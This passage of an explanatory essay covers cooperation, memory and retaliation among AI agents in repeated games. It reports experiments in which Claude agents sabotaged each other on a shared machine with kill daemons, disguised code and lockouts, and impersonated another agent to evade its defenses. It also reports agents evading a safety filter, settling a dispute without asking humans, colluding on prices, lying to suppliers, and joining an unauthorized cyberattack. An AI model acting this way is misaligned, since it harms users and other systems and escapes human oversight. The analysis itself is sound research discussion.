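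Liu and colleagues acknowledge that forward-looking reasoning usually leads to cooperation. It did in 98% of the examples that passed their filter for this style, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. They point out that it did not simply memorize a label, since the cooperative move in training was A0, while in the traveler's dilemma A0 is the lowest claim. But a general habit of cooperating would carry over to new games just as well as thinking ahead would. They do not report two tests that would help separate these explanations. One is to train another copy on equally cooperative reasoning that never mentions the future. The other is to have the model play against a constant defector, where an agent that thinks ahead should eventually stop cooperating.

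### What copies of small models leave open

Each model played only against copies of itself. A model that retaliates too readily therefore faced a partner that did the same, and the effect may be smaller with a more patient partner. The results also don't capture the main advantage of a long memory, which is protection against a partner that repeatedly exploits the agent. Forgetting a defection does little harm between copies that mostly tend to cooperate.

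Three runs per setting is also a small sample when the outcome depends on early accidents. With 40 rounds visible in the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation with a standard deviation of 47 points. Those figures imply that the agents cooperated almost throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two. With ten rounds visible, they cooperated in every round of all three runs. The overall decline in cooperation across many models and games is more reliable than any single percentage.

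None of the models has more than about 120 billion parameters, and stronger systems may handle long records better. Within the study, however, size alone does not explain the results. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma at every record length of one round or more, but almost stopped cooperating in the trust game.

### Why longer memory helps in theory

In principle, remembering more should not make a player worse off, because the player can ignore the extra rounds. It also makes new strategies possible. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, studied "all-or-none" strategies, in which a player cooperates only if both players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift is the version with k = 1. If both players use k = 2 and Ben defects by mistake, their moves differ in that round, so both defect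 in the next two. Their moves have then matched for two rounds, and both return to cooperation.

A larger k means a longer punishment, which can deter defection even when the recipient gains little more from help than the helper gives up. The strategy is an equilibrium when b/c, the ratio of the recipient's gain to the helper's loss, is at least (k + 1)/k. This minimum ratio is 2 when k = 1 and 1.5 when k = 2.

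Longer punishments also make mistakes more damaging. With k = 80, one mistake would lead to 80 rounds of mutual defection, and any further mistake would restart the count. If 1% of moves go wrong, two players have about a 20% chance of getting through 80 rounds without another mistake. A player with a long memory would therefore do better with a small k.

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, show that a longer memory also allows a milder response to each defection. Suppose a player counts the partner's defections in the last n rounds and always cooperates if there were none. In a very long game, cooperation is an equilibrium if, after k defections, the player cooperates with probability no higher than

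1 − (k/n) × (c/b).

Each remembered defection must therefore lower the chance of cooperation by at least c/(nb). In the prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues used, b is twice c, so the reduction is 50 percentage points for a player who remembers one round, 25 for two rounds and about 0.6 for 80. The total punishment is the same for every n. The player remembers a defection for n rounds, and over that time the partner loses c/b acts of help on average. Each act is worth b, so the partner loses c, the same amount they saved by defecting.

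Earlier rounds also help a player interpret the latest one. A single defection after 79 cooperative rounds is more likely to be a mistake than one that follows many others, but a player who remembers only the last round has to treat both the same way. People in the noisy laboratory games seemed to use earlier rounds to make this distinction. In evolutionary simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, longer memory increased cooperation most when strategies could respond to the order of past moves, and much less when they could only count them. The successful strategies with two rounds of memory tended to respond more strongly to a defection in the last round than to one in the round before.

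Other models give mixed results. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) found that longer memory makes cooperation easier to evolve, especially in small groups. But *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel, 2012) describes a network in which societies with very limited memory cooperate more. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) modeled competition between players with different memory capacities. Players with more complex strategies often lost to those with simpler ones, although the group as a whole did best when everyone used complex strategies.

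### People who see up to four past rounds

Liu and colleagues compare their result with an experiment on people, *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In it, 368 students in Beijing played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in the same proportions (3, 2, 1 and 0). They played in groups of eight and met a random, anonymous member of the group each round. Because they could not recognize one another, they could use only the history the screen showed, which covered between zero and four of their past rounds with that partner, depending on the group.

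Without any history, cooperation fell to about 10%. It was highest, at about 60%, among students who saw two past rounds. That was significantly higher than among those who saw none or four, but not significantly higher than among those who saw one or three.

Ma and colleagues found that students who saw a longer record of mutual cooperation were less likely to defect, but students who saw two or more rounds of mutual defection were less likely to try cooperating again than those who saw only one. Students also responded more strongly to a partner's defections than to the partner's cooperation. These results resemble those for the language models, where a long record could support either cooperation or defection.

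The comparison is limited. Four rounds on a screen are not much to keep track of, though Liu and colleagues describe the students as overwhelmed by historical noise. The experiment also doesn't show what people would do with 80 rounds.

### Matching the response to the length of the record

The theory and the experiments are compatible because they concern different rules. The equilibrium results describe rules suited to the agent's memory length, and the simulations favor rules that earn well. A language model may not have learned to adjust its response when its designers show it more rounds.

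A longer memory can prolong conflict. Suppose each defection a player remembers makes it 2 percentage points more likely to defect in every round. A defection remembered for two rounds then provokes 0.04 further defections on average, and the conflict soon dies out. One remembered for 80 rounds provokes 1.6, each of which provokes more, so defection spreads even though the player responds no more harshly in any one round.

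To sustain cooperation, each defection must provoke enough retaliation to deter the partner, but less than one further defection on average, so that the conflict ends. Under the formula from Glynatsi and colleagues, the minimum is c/b, which is half a defection in the prisoner's dilemma above. A player who remembers the last 80 rounds can stay in this range if each defection in those rounds raises their chance of defecting by between about 0.6 and 1.25 percentage points. Tit-for-tat is just outside the range because it answers each defection with exactly one.

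This is only a possible explanation of the decline, because Liu and colleagues did not measure how strongly their agents responded to each defection. A response of 20 to 33 percentage points per defection would fit GPT-OSS-20B's sharp drop in cooperation between three and five visible rounds, since each defection would then lead to fewer than one further defection on average with three visible rounds and more than one with five.

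Designers could limit an agent's response without hiding the record. The agent could consider what share of the visible rounds were defections, give recent rounds more weight, or offer cooperation again after a fixed period of mutual defection. Liu and colleagues propose studying selective forgetting and summaries of past play. Showing the agent only the last two rounds would be easier, but a partner could then exploit it by defecting every third round, because the agent would see two rounds of cooperation before each new defection. A record of 80 rounds would show 26 or 27 defections, too many to look accidental.

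## AI agents with conflicting tasks on one computer

Unlike the agents in those games, which had an accurate list of moves, agents that share a computer may have to infer what the others did and why. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its Claude models got this wrong at first.

Anthropic gave three copies of the same model a computer each, plus access to a shared fourth computer that ran the server side of an application, written in Python. Each copy had instructions to convert the server program to a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. Each copy started with no information about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model.

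### From interference to sabotage

The trouble could start with both agents only following their instructions. If one agent installs its Rust version on the shared machine, the agent converting to TypeScript may find that its own version no longer runs. It then reinstalls that version, which undoes the first agent's work.

With every model tested, though, the agents quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Psychologists call this kind of mistake hostile attribution, which means reading hostile intent into an act that has another explanation. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged the others', and their methods became harsher as the conflict went on. Some wrote programs that kept shutting down the other agents' work automatically. Others planted harmful code that looked as if another agent had written it, or cut off the others' access to the machine.

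More experience would not necessarily correct an agent that mistakes conflicting instructions for sabotage. In the noisy laboratory games, a second defection in a row was good evidence of a constant defector. But an agent with conflicting instructions will keep replacing the others' versions, just as a saboteur would, so repeated interference doesn't distinguish the two. Retaliation can then make the false belief come true, because once an agent has attacked the others' work, they have good reason to defend themselves against it, and their defenses look like further attacks. Disguised code adds a form of crosstalk, since the victim may retaliate against an uninvolved agent.

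Agents could also know what the others were working on and still not cooperate. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's automatic defenses would leave it alone. It evidently knew which language the other agent was using, but in the plan that Anthropic quotes, it used this knowledge only to get past the defenses.

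Anthropic says that behavior in real use inspired the experiment. A possible source is an incident in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, versions of one model with different safeguards. During internal use, a faulty setup sometimes started several agents in the same workspace, where they had to share files and a limit on requests. They were only solving math problems, and nobody had given them incompatible goals, but many shut down the agents they shared resources with and used disguises and decoys to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly attributed the shutdowns to a safety filter reacting to words in their reasoning, and changed their vocabulary. Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare and had observed one instance.

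### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The rest remained unsettled.

| Model | How its episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all, with dozens still unsettled after four hours |
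| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by force first and then by truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, sometimes after one agent had used force |

Mythos 5 ended about 118 of its 120 episodes in a truce, but some of those truces came only after one agent had locked out the others. Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked out other agents before resolving the conflict, and warns that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. A Mythos Preview agent considering a lockout called it "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues," then reasoned that the alternative might be an endless fight that left the system unusable.

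Fear of retaliation is unlikely to explain why an agent would reverse a lockout, because the agents it locked out can do little to retaliate. The agent in control gave up an advantage it should have kept if it cared only about finishing its own conversion. It may have given some weight to the other agents' tasks, or expected people to disapprove of the lockout. It is unclear whether Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to cooperate in such situations or whether the behavior emerged without that training.

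### What ended the fighting

The agents got out of the conflict when they recognized that the others had conflicting instructions and bore them no ill will. Building better defenses makes sense against a saboteur, but it doesn't resolve a conflict with a colleague who has contrary orders, because neither agent can change the orders.

In many of the episodes that ended well, agents left each other written messages apologizing and proposing a truce. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.) Agents also removed the harmful programs they had installed. An apology alone would have proved little, for the reasons given earlier, and it would not have stopped the damage, because a program that automatically shuts down other agents' work keeps doing so after its author has agreed to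 peace. The other agents could check that the program was gone, although an agent that still had access could presumably have put it back quickly.

The agents still had to settle which language the program would use. Many asked a human to intervene, but in several Mythos 5 episodes they instead held a contest over which version performed best. In one, the Rust agent proposed an objective, measurable test. Its private reasoning shows that it expected Rust to win, called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and looked for measures the others would accept as neutral. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed over the program.

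A contest is a reasonable way for the agents to settle their conflict, but they chose it among themselves, and it left two of the three sets of instructions unfulfilled. A commentary on the experiment raises this problem in its title, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026). Like sellers who keep prices high, the agents cooperated with one another while people outside the agreement bore the loss. Asking a human is slower but leaves the choice with someone entitled to make it. Anthropic wants agents that can work unsupervised and also know when to stop and defer to a person, and it acknowledges that these aims are in tension.

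### How this differs from a prisoner's dilemma

The rules of a prisoner's dilemma define which move is a defection, but on the shared machine the same act could be routine work or sabotage. The first harmful act was probably routine work, and forgiving it after retaliating would not have prevented the fight. The agents needed the leniency that people showed in noisy games and a way to find out what had happened.

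The payoffs differ too. Three agents cannot each convert the same program to a different language, so mutual cooperation cannot make all their tasks succeed. An agent whose only goal is to finish its own task does better by winning than by agreeing to another agent's language. A truce makes sense if the agent also cares about keeping the application running, or about what its user would want after learning of the conflict. A human programmer in this position would probably stop and ask.

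Lockouts also weaken the usual reason for cooperating, which is the prospect of retaliation. An agent with enough control over the machine can leave the others unable to respond, so it has a reason to lock them out first, even when further rounds are likely. Restricting each agent's control over the others' access would remove this option.

The rates also don't measure how often such conflicts occur. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that the researchers assigned the conflicting tasks and gave the agents full privileges. The 98% is therefore the share of conflicts set up by Anthropic in which the agents reached a truce. Each agent faced only copies of itself, so the figure doesn't show how Mythos 5 would fare against two Opus 4.6 agents that kept fighting.

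### When copies defect together

Copies of one model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously, which sharply reduced their payoffs. Anthropic reports this in a single sentence, without the payoffs or the number of rounds, so the reason for the defection is uncertain. If the agents knew which round was the last, they could have reasoned alike and stopped cooperating at the same point. Communication did not prevent the defection, although a private channel had quickly led to collusion in Anthropic's pricing game.

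In theory, copies have a reason to cooperate that strangers lack. With the usual payoffs, two copies that are certain to make the same choice get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so both should cooperate. An agent that follows what philosophers call causal decision theory treats the other's move as already fixed, so it will still defect, for the same reason as in a single round. In tests of related problems, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 followed causal decision theory less often than earlier models had. This does not show that copies of Mythos 5 would cooperate in a repeated game, where they may also disagree about whether the other agents are copies.

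When copies of the same agent defect simultaneously, there is no victim who could forgive and no single offender who could make amends. Their similarity can speed up the return to cooperation or prevent it, depending on the rule they share. Copies that use tit-for-tat would keep defecting, while copies that use win-stay, lose-shift would cooperate again in the next round.

The same problem arose in another of Anthropic's experiments, in which a larger group of agents managed queues of jobs for a shared system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times per second to get their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. One agent might have gained from doing this alone, but because all of them did it, they blocked one another.

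Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different companies. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing resources, but says this would depend on their instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

### Resisting exploitation without starting fights

An agent could avoid most fights over a shared machine by giving way immediately, but then others could easily exploit it. Training an agent to stand up for itself has also caused problems. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, describes an example in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds in a business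 simulation called Vending-Bench Arena.

According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other bad behavior, and left it out for Opus 4.8. The testing company Andon Labs then ran the new model in Vending-Bench 2, where an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, negotiating with suppliers by email. The table shows the final balances at two levels of reasoning effort.

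| Model | High effort | Maximum effort | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 | Dishonesty and other misconduct |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 | No clear misconduct of this kind, but easier to scam and worse at negotiating |

Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 at both settings, and at maximum effort it finished with 73% less. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to scams and poor deals. But the comparison can't establish that resistance to exploitation itself made Opus 4.7 dishonest, because Anthropic added and removed that training together with training in business skills. The business training could have rewarded lying by itself, and the two models may have differed in other ways.

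Later models again combined business success with misconduct. Andon Labs had Fable 5 compete with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Vending-Bench Arena, and told the agents that only the most profitable would continue operating. Only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. It sent about six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and even adjusting for this, it colluded more than twice as often. In its reasoning, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead. Andon Labs also reported that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that called for refunds.

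The instruction to maximize profits relative to rivals' probably contributed to this behavior. A similar sentence made four of the five models in Pal and colleagues' study defect constantly. But the instruction can't explain why Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 in the same contest. Fable 5 is also the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which reached truces in 98% of the conflicts over the shared machine, so a model can reliably reach truces in one setting and still deceive or collude in another.

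Anderson says the aim is to build agents that others cannot exploit but that still avoid unnecessary conflict. He adds that training agents to resist exploitation may tie them more firmly to their current goal and make them harder for people to correct. Training them only to cooperate may make them defer too readily to other agents. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to other agents when they jointly carried out an unauthorized cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. Some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it.

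These dangers suggest that designers cannot solve the problem by making an agent more or less trusting in general. Anthropic bases this argument on two experiments on how agents use information from others. In the first, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In the second, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, so to choose correctly they had to believe individual members who held contrary evidence. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models.

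Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, even though a more suspicious agent would do better in the first and worse in the second. It seems to have been better at judging whom to believe, which could make it easier to resist exploitation without escalating. An agent that finds its work overwritten on a shared machine has to make a similar judgment, but it can also ask what the other agent is trying to do before it retaliates.
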